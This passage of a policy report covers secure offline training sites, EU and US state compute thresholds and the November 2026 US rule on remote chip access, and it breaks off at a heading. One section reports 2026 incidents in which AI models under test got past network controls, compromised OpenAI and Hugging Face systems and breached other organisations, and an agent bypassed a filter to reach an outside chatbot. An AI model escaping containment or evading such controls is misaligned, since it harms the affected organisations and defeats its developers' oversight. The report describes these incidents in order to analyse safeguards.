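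Inside it, the most sensitive weights stay in enclaves, each within a single building. All training, fine-tuning and inference on those weights happens there, and only approved code may run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth makes stealing the weights slow even if other defences fail. Experiments that AI models carry out themselves run in confined environments outside the enclaves. An RL run could perhaps be split the same way, with the generators inside the enclaves and the sandboxes outside, since mostly text would pass between them.

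Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training across several sites. They mention a speculative alternative, RL in which the sites exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. If each step took 20 minutes, the sites would train separately for 72 steps at a time. DiLoCo's original pretraining experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss in performance, so 72 steps is not obviously too long, but nobody has shown that such infrequent exchanges work for RL on a frontier model.

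Incoming data are a harder problem. The draft requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked them for attempts to corrupt the model. Reviewing 1.5 million examples at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, so reviewers would have to rely heavily on the software. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no method reliably detects sophisticated attacks of this kind.

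The draft does not describe any existing laboratory. Its developers want companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and say that some of the necessary chip security features take years to develop. A government effort, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), is at an even earlier stage. This July draft surveys the threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations.

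### The failures of 2026

Developers isolate systems both to keep attackers out and to contain a model while they train or test it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that containment failed in July 2026, when models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that separated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was unreleased, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had missed several warning signs beforehand, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

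OpenAI then put a two-week pause on RL training aimed at deployment and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

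In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI also announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

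The August pauses applied to RL and to tests of agents, where a model acts and its surroundings respond. In supervised fine-tuning, the model only reads prepared text, so it has no opportunity to act. RL, the hardest stage to supply at a closed site, therefore also gives the model the most chances to escape.

These incidents are poor evidence against complete physical separation, because OpenAI's systems had a route to the internet behind their controls and a physically separated site would not. They do show that filtering a connection is not equivalent to removing it. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

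### Judging a claim that a stage "can be done offline"

Anyone assessing such a claim should first find out how large the model was, whether the developer trained all its weights or only an adapter, how many chip-hours the work took, and whether the model gained a new ability or only a new style or format. They should also find out who made the examples or tasks, whether a teacher, grader or tool outside the site responded during the work, and whether the system was fully disconnected or had a filtered connection.

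LMSYS's run with Kimi K3 holds up well under these questions, although LMSYS did not present it as offline work. The run used open weights, mathematics problems and software, all of which staff could carry into a closed room with 64 chips. It supports the claim that a small, isolated team can make a very large open model better at competition mathematics in half a day, but it is weak evidence that the same team could repeat an RL run the size of Beam's.

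## Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold applies to the total computing used to develop a model, whether the developer did it on one large cluster, on chips spread over the internet or on a few servers in a closed room. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York use 10^26. At 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 1,100 H100s to reach 10^25 in 8.6 months and about 11,000 to reach 10^26 in the same time. With all of Colossus 2, a developer could reach 10^25 in about five hours and 10^26 in about two days. Whether a law affects the later stages of development depends on which computing it includes in the total.

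The first legal compute threshold was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models and a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP per second for data centres (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). About 100,000 H100s reach that peak, and each of the five sites in Epoch's late-2026 table has more than seven times that capacity. The data-centre threshold applied to a cluster regardless of how its owner used it. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, and the European and state thresholds described here apply only to models.

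### What counts in the European Union

The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses a "systemic risk", so stricter duties apply.

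The operative words in Article 51 are "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says this includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Synthetic data are training data that a model has generated. The guidelines go into more detail:

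| Computing | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Yes, including examples it discards |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
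| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

The list doesn't mention RL rollouts, but they fit the description of private synthetic data because the model generates them, the developer trains on them, and outsiders normally can't see them. On this reading, a developer also has to count the rollouts it discards. Gnani, for example, discarded many of its rollouts. Inference after release doesn't count, so a customer who adds tools or pays for longer reasoning doesn't increase the total.

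Developers may estimate the total from chip time or from the size of the model and its training data. The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the true figure. A developer who reports 9×10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.17×10^25, which is over the threshold. Operations count equally in every number format, so training in 8 bits does not lower the total.

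A developer should make this estimate before pretraining starts. Once it knows the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the first estimate is lower, the developer has to keep tracking the model's total compute, because the Commission treats everything the same developer does after pretraining as work on the same model. A long RL stage can therefore take a model over the threshold months after pretraining ended, and even after its release.

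A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the stricter duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

### Who has to do what

The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. When many contributors train a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. This matters for training over the internet because Covenant-72B, which was trained this way, was already large enough to count as a general-purpose model.

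According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU also need a representative there. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. Providers of models with systemic risk get no such exemption and must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights and hardware from attack.

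The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

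The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who counts compute differently risks a dispute.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission considers a change significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. It chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new training text takes more computing on a larger model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models.

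A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the modification, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, and the modifier takes on the stricter duties.

The Commission expects few modifications to pass the limit at present, and there is good reason to think important ones will stay below it. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with 5.5% of the chip time of V3's pretraining. Another company that did the same to V3's public weights would probably have stayed far below the one-third limit. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning with little data and far less computing quickly changed what an open model could do.

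For models below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to changing the weights, which may leave out the rollouts in RL. Suppose the weight updates in an RL run took 30% of the computing used to train the original model. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token for an update and 2 for generation, the whole run would have taken 40%. The company would then become a provider only if rollouts counted.

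California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit instead. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3×10^25 FLOP. That is nearly as much compute as the whole pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". This list does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so whether they count is more open to dispute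 than under the Commission's guidelines.

The law is about catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that these include contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to $1 billion in damage, expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model evading its developer's control. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties:

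- publish a framework for managing these risks
- publish a report before releasing a new frontier model
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents to the same office

Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must produce the framework. A report is also due for a substantially modified model, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A developer that adds a large RL stage to a model it has already released may therefore have to publish a new report.

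New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation in that version as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities". In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that removed both the distillation provision and the cost test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Act's definition of a frontier model now follows California's, and a distilled model is covered only if it passes 10^26 operations itself.

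New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and like California's law, it places additional duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists safety plans, transparency reports and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents among the act's requirements. The final version does not require outside audits.

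### Three models under the rules

The table applies these rules to three invented models, assuming that their developers offer them in all three places.

| Model | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| New model pretrained with 5×10^25 FLOP | Stricter duties for its developer | Not covered, unless later stages add more than 5×10^25 FLOP |
| Open model of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, to which another company adds RL worth a tenth of that | Original developer keeps its duties, and the other company normally gets none | Not covered |
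| Small student distilled from a frontier model, about 10^24 FLOP in total | Basic duties for the student's developer | Not covered |

**A new model pretrained with 5×10^25 FLOP** would reach five times the EU threshold. The developer knows this in advance, so it has to notify the Commission before training. Releasing the weights openly would not reduce its duties. Whether the two American states' laws apply depends on how much compute the developer uses after pretraining. Post-training worth 10% of pretraining, roughly DeepSeek-V3.2's share, would bring the total to 5.5×10^25 FLOP. RL at the upper estimate for Beam, three quarters of pretraining FLOP, would bring it to 8.8×10^25. If RL used slightly more compute than pretraining, the total would pass 10^26 and the state laws would apply, though the full set of duties would still depend on the company's revenue.

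If a company adds RL to an open model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and the RL uses a tenth of that compute, the run takes 3.8×10^24 FLOP. That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but far below a third of the original model's compute, so the company doesn't become a provider under the guidelines. If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the fallback limit of 3.3×10^24 FLOP would apply and the same RL run would exceed it. The company would then have to notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties. If the original developer had done the RL itself, it would have had to include the new version's risks in its own assessment.

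In the two states, the total of 4.2×10^25 FLOP is well below the threshold of 10^26. If the original model had used 9.5×10^25 FLOP, a tenth more would push the total past the threshold, and lawyers could argue over whether the company that added only that tenth had "trained" a frontier model.

**A distilled student.** Suppose a developer pretrains a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2×10^23 FLOP. Training it on the 200 million exchanges from the earlier example, at 2,000 tokens each, adds only about 2×10^22 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the compute the teacher used to write the answers also counts if the collection is private. In that example, the teacher used 3×10^23 FLOP, about 15 times as much as training the student on the answers. The total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

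The developer of a student like this has to estimate part of its total compute without knowing how large the other company's model is. A rough estimate is enough, because the guidelines leave out the teacher's training. Counting the training of a teacher the size of Grok 4 would put the student at 50 times the threshold.

A developer who starts from someone else's open model of the same size would not even become a provider, because training on the exchanges takes less than 3% of the computing used to train the original model. The guidelines are less clear about a company that distils its own frontier model. Under them, later development by the same provider counts as part of one model's life, and distillation is listed among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. The small version might therefore have the same status as the large one, even though its own computing is far below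 10^25 FLOP.

### The case for a threshold

Regulators need a way to decide which of many thousands of models to examine, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that one of the best criteria is the amount of computing used to train a model. More training compute reliably reduces a model's prediction errors. Developers can't train a model without it, can estimate it before they start, and can let others verify it afterwards. Frontier training compute is also so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies without the law naming them.

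Unlike capability tests, compute estimates can be made before a model exists, so the developer of the 5×10^25 model can start its risk assessment early. A developer also can't easily pass the threshold by accident, since it has to reserve the chips beforehand.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as a measure of danger, and they want every threshold to come with a way of updating it. They point out that some abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do arithmetic until training passed about 2×10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning can also add abilities with very little computing.

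Compute thresholds need updating as algorithms improve and training runs grow. Research has found that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could achieve with 10^24 FLOP what took 10^25 when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The largest training runs have also grown, and training Grok 4 took 50 times the EU threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far behind the leaders, while missing models that would have been among the leaders when the law was passed.

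### The case against

Caputo raised a more basic objection in January 2025. He argued that nearly all frontier AI rules assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities, and that this assumption was failing. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. The supply of text was also limited, at an estimated 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. If progress came from reasoning and other methods instead, more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators would no longer know which ones to watch.

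He also expected the EU threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The Commission can't evaluate every general-purpose model, so in practice it would use a clear number to decide where to spend its time. He doubted that the threshold would cover reasoning models unless the Commission stretched the words about cumulative computation "quite far".

Six months after Caputo's draft, the Commission published guidelines that extended the compute count to fine-tuning and private synthetic data, and California's law names RL. Pretraining has also kept growing at some companies, and a developer that does RL on Grok 4's scale exceeds both thresholds regardless of which stages count. Caputo's criticism is therefore much weaker on these points.

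It remains strong for efficient models some way below the largest. For DeepSeek-R1, V3's training and R1's reported post-training together took about 4×10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Beam's pretraining and RL took at most about 6×10^24 FLOP, despite its large RL run. Both models stay below the threshold even when RL is counted. Counting RL also doesn't capture abilities that a user gains by paying for more inference, which was Ord's concern.

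### Proposed repairs

Of the possible fixes, lawmakers have gone furthest in adopting the one that counts compute from all stages. This closes the loophole of moving compute from pretraining to RL, but it makes the total harder to check. Outsiders can estimate the compute used in pretraining from a model's size and training data, but only the developer knows the number of discarded rollouts or private synthetic examples.

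Lawmakers could also count the teacher's training, as New York's first version in effect did. This would cover the distilled student above, but also many models that pose no unusual risk. Without a further test, such a rule would have applied to the Shanghai researchers who fine-tuned Qwen on o1's answers. New York's "similar capabilities" requirement was one such test, and applying it would have required a way to measure similarity.

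A law can also set thresholds based on a company's finances. New York's original act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended act and California's law use revenue instead, which is easier to check because companies already report it for other purposes. But under a revenue test, a new company with a billion dollars from investors and few customers would count as small, however large its cluster. A test based on total computing spending would cover such a company. It would also include the experiments that the EU leaves out, which matter because final training runs are a minor part of a laboratory's spending on development computing.

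Both states apply the revenue test in addition to the 10^26 compute threshold, so it only reduces the number of companies with full duties. To cover efficient developers like DeepSeek or Reflection AI, a law would have to apply to companies that meet either test.

Capability tests address lawmakers' concerns most directly, and the EU already has a legal basis for them. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can use secondary legislation to add benchmarks to the criteria or change the 10^25 figure. However, a score depends on how the testers run the model, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A law that set a limit on scores would also have to specify the software, the reasoning setting and the budget.

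Tests also need people who can carry them out, and Caputo proposes more capacity for regulators as well as more transparency from companies. He would have governments monitor data, inference computing and new algorithms as well as training. This is compatible with Pistillo and colleagues' filter, in which regulators use a compute threshold to choose which models to test first, then use the tests to choose which of those models need further rules. For models below the threshold, such as R1, the EU has to rely on its power to designate them, which requires someone to notice their capabilities.

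## Chip export and cloud access controls

A developer that passes a compute threshold takes on duties but can keep training. Export controls act earlier, by limiting who can get the chips. The United States uses them mainly against China, and since November 2026 the controls have covered chips Chinese companies rent abroad as well as chips they buy. How much a control affects a stage of development depends on what the developer must get from others at that stage.

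| What the developer gets | US control in December 2026 | Stages it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to China | Licence needed and normally refused, except that some less powerful chips get a case-by-case review | Every stage, in proportion to the chips it needs |
| Computing rented abroad | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | Pretraining, large RL runs, serving many users |
| Weights of a finished model | No specific control since 19 November | Fine-tuning and augmentation |
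| Answers from a finished model | No chip rule, only the safeguards of the company selling access | Distillation |

### From buying chips to renting them

As the United States tightened its rules on chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this happened because Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared they could legally rent time on them in neighbouring countries. The chips stayed in the foreign data centre, and the customer used them over the internet.

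It is now disputed whether companies headquartered in China could ever legally rent advanced chips located in third countries. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether that included a company that only rents the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older guidance from the agency that providing computing capacity is a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency now maintains that the 2023 wording has always covered some rentals.

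Meanwhile, the government relaxed its policy on sales. In January 2026 it began to review licence applications for some less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments of that chip to customers for use in the United States. A qualified independent laboratory has to check every shipment before it leaves the country. The Chinese recipient has to screen its own customers so that companies on US restriction lists can't use the chips remotely.

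The limit could still allow many chips to reach China. If Nvidia shipped a hypothetical 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply for licences to send another 100,000 to China, though the government can refuse any application. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about five months. A generous licensing policy for sales could therefore easily outweigh a strict one for rentals.

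### How the November rule works

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, as a recent executive order requires. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting computing in third countries.

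The rule regulates the movement of chips, not the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts too.

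The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre. If the data centre starts to provide that much computing to a Chinese company, the agency treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs a licence. The National Law Review (2026) adds that suppliers must warn their customers about this in advance.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides that company with models. The supplier therefore has to ask the data centre how it checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the agency presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

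An exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing products in an online shop or posts in a social media feed. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content are excluded. The computing must serve only recommender systems, so a company can't train a language model on the same cluster, even at other times of day. Katten points out that the official text is inconsistent, because its introduction says operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

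A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. Every shipment of covered chips to these countries now needs a licence, regardless of the data centre's size. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption applies only to this country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to give a Chinese customer access to more than 12 million TPP.

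Data centres that were already providing that much computing to companies from the listed countries have 90 days to get a licence. The American broadcaster VOA reports that guidance of 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. The law firm AnJie Broad warns in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that operators must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that it is unclear what happens to those still waiting, and that the agency has not explained how it will decide individual cases.

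Ninety days can be long enough to finish a pretraining run. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 54 days on 2,048 chips, almost three times what the new threshold allows. A developer with a similar cluster abroad could have started a run on the day the rule took effect and finished it a month before the deadline.

The November rule also formally repeals the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In January 2025, the framework introduced a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

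The repeal changes little in practice, because the control was never in force and wouldn't have covered models with public weights. But it leaves the new rule covering only computing. A Chinese developer that pretrains a model on foreign chips can move the weights to China and post-train the model on a smaller cluster there.

### What 12 million TPP permits

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

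**TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips**

The H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

The data-centre threshold in Biden's executive order, a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second, was about 130 times as high. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s can perform this much computing in 90 days:

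**750 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.3×10^24 FLOP**

That is about two thirds of the computing used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how long the examples from earlier sections would take on 750 H100s. It assumes 40% utilisation for sizes given in FLOP and the original speed per chip for sizes given in chip-hours.

| Work | Size | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one pass of supervised fine-tuning | 7×10^20 FLOP | 40 minutes |
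| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | 5,000 chip-hours | 7 hours |
| Gnani's adaptation of an open model | 53,000 chip-hours | 3 days |
| Distillation from 200 million short exchanges | 9×10^22 FLOP | 3.5 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, reported post-training | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 130 days |
| A model at the EU threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 4 years |
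| A run of Grok 4's size | 5×10^26 FLOP | 53 years |

Supervised fine-tuning, distillation and RL on the scale of R1 fall well below the threshold. Memory isn't an obstacle either, since 750 H100s have 60 TB in total and full fine-tuning of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters needs about 45 TB, not counting working memory. Training an adapter for the same model took only 64 GB300s, about a fifth of the threshold.

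The largest RL runs use more computing capacity than the threshold permits. The 1,920 chips that updated Beam's weights had nearly six times the permitted capacity, and all 10,500 chips in the run had about 32 times. On 330 GB300s, which have roughly the capacity of 750 H100s, Beam's RL would have taken up to two and a half years. The threshold therefore restricts large RL runs as well as pretraining.

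The rule also applies to inference, because it counts capacity regardless of how the customer uses it. By the earlier estimate, a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 8,700 H100s to give 100 million users 20 short answers each a day. At the threshold, it could serve between 8 and 9 million users at that rate. A Chinese company that serves customers worldwide from data centres in Southeast Asia could easily exceed the threshold.

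A cap on computing capacity limits how fast a developer can train, not how much compute it can use in total, so a patient developer can exceed any of these figures. Over 8.6 months, the longest run Epoch AI considers worthwhile, 750 H100s can perform about 6.7×10^24 FLOP. That is twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and two thirds of the EU threshold. At the 18% utilisation that Reflection AI measured when it pretrained Beam, a run of V3's size would take more than nine months instead of 130 days.

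Efficient model design can also make the limit less severe. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.AI, as having roughly 3 trillion parameters, but doesn't say how many are active. If 40 billion are active and the model trains on 20 trillion tokens, pretraining takes 4.8×10^24 FLOP, or about six months at the threshold. A dense model with a tenth as many total parameters would take almost four years on the same text.

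### Where the limit is unclear

A Chinese company can't always rent 750 H100s freely. Holland & Knight report that, according to the agency, the 2023 control already requires a licence for chips going to a data centre where a company from a listed country remotely uses more than half of the computing. A site with 500 H100s used mostly by one Chinese developer is well below 12 million TPP but may still need a licence. To rent 750 without one, the developer would have to find a data centre with at least 1,500 H100s and other customers for the rest.

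The wording also leaves open whether the limit of 12 million TPP applies to each customer or to all customers from the listed countries together, according to AnJie Broad. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, their combined computing would exceed the limit, but each start-up would be well below it on its own.

The limit also applies across linked data centres, which are sites with a physical or digital connection that lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Two sites are not linked just because they belong to the same company. This definition prevents an operator from avoiding the limit by labelling one large cluster as several small ones.

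It is harder to apply when the customer connects the sites. Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of eight unrelated cloud companies and uses low-communication training. Assuming Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for lost efficiency, the eight groups of chips could complete a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's in about ten months. They would be working on the same job, but the cloud companies would not be sharing resources with one another. A government lawyer could argue that the sites were linked during the run, but each company might reply that it had no way of knowing about the other seven.

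RL is easier to divide across sites, so a developer could keep the training chips in China and rent the chips that generate training samples in several other countries. The look-through provisions don't settle whether those rented sites count together.

Renting inside the United States is another gap. AnJie Broad reads the rule as covering only data centres outside the country. On that reading, the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because nobody exports anything. However, American authorities could find that company and cut it off more easily than one renting abroad.

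Several of these questions, and the rule itself, could end up in court. The agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agency thought it needed new legislation. The agency tries to avoid the problem by defining a change of customer as a transfer of chips, but this contradicts its old guidance that computing capacity is a service. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the agency may still change it.

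### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.AI was behind schedule on GLM-5.5. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had planned to release the model in November. One of them blamed the delay partly on safeguards American companies had introduced against distillation, and expected the new chip rule to push the release from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

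A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally arrive in early 2027. The new estimate is mid-2027, according to the Ukrainian news site GSMinfo (*Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, 2026).

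Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that he expects measures against distillation to soon slow post-training, and with it the smaller releases between flagship models. He said limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large pretraining runs for the flagships.

The running times largely support Chan's division. At the threshold, a flagship pretraining run can take months or years, while distillation takes only days, so renting more chips won't help a developer that can't get the teacher model's answers. But the division leaves out large-scale RL, which needs far more chips than the rule allows even though it is post-training.

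Events at Z.AI fit the division less well. Distillation safeguards reportedly delayed GLM-5.5, a flagship model, while Z.AI released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Chan's account would suggest the opposite order. This may be because Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and already had the data it needed. The flagship also goes through post-training, and may depend more on new answers from better models. It is also four times as large, so it could be late for ordinary technical reasons.

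The reports are weak evidence about the chip rule in particular. The rule was a week old when Reuters published its article, and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until February. The rule can hardly explain why Z.AI missed a release date in November, and Reuters' sources, whose statements about computing were all forecasts, didn't claim that it did.

Moonshot's forecast also assumes tighter restrictions than the rule imposes. Data centres can apply for licences, and a company can still rent some capacity without one. The delay could be short if the government approves most applications, but refusing them all would have nearly the same effect as the loss of all overseas computing that the source described.

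Moonshot's own dealings are somewhat better evidence. Cornelißen reports that, according to The Information, Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. GSMinfo mentions reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At $7.19 an hour, a recent market price for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, more than seven times the threshold. A company that pays such sums probably has no equally good supply at home. But the reported deal doesn't show how long Moonshot would need to find such a supply.

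The sources' anonymity is another reason for caution. An employee may prefer to blame a late model on Washington rather than on the company's engineers. American officials and AI companies also have an interest in showing that their measures work. Moonshot denies that distillation improved K3 and attributes the gains to changes in the model's design, so it is hard to say how much the new safeguards would hinder the company. It has also reportedly started using answers from Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the effect of those safeguards may be temporary.

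A better test would compare companies over the next year. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. If limited computing power is the main obstacle, Moonshot's and Alibaba's next flagship models should arrive later than DeepSeek's. If all three companies' models are late by about the same amount, the safeguards against distillation are a more likely cause.

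### Chips already in China, and Huawei's

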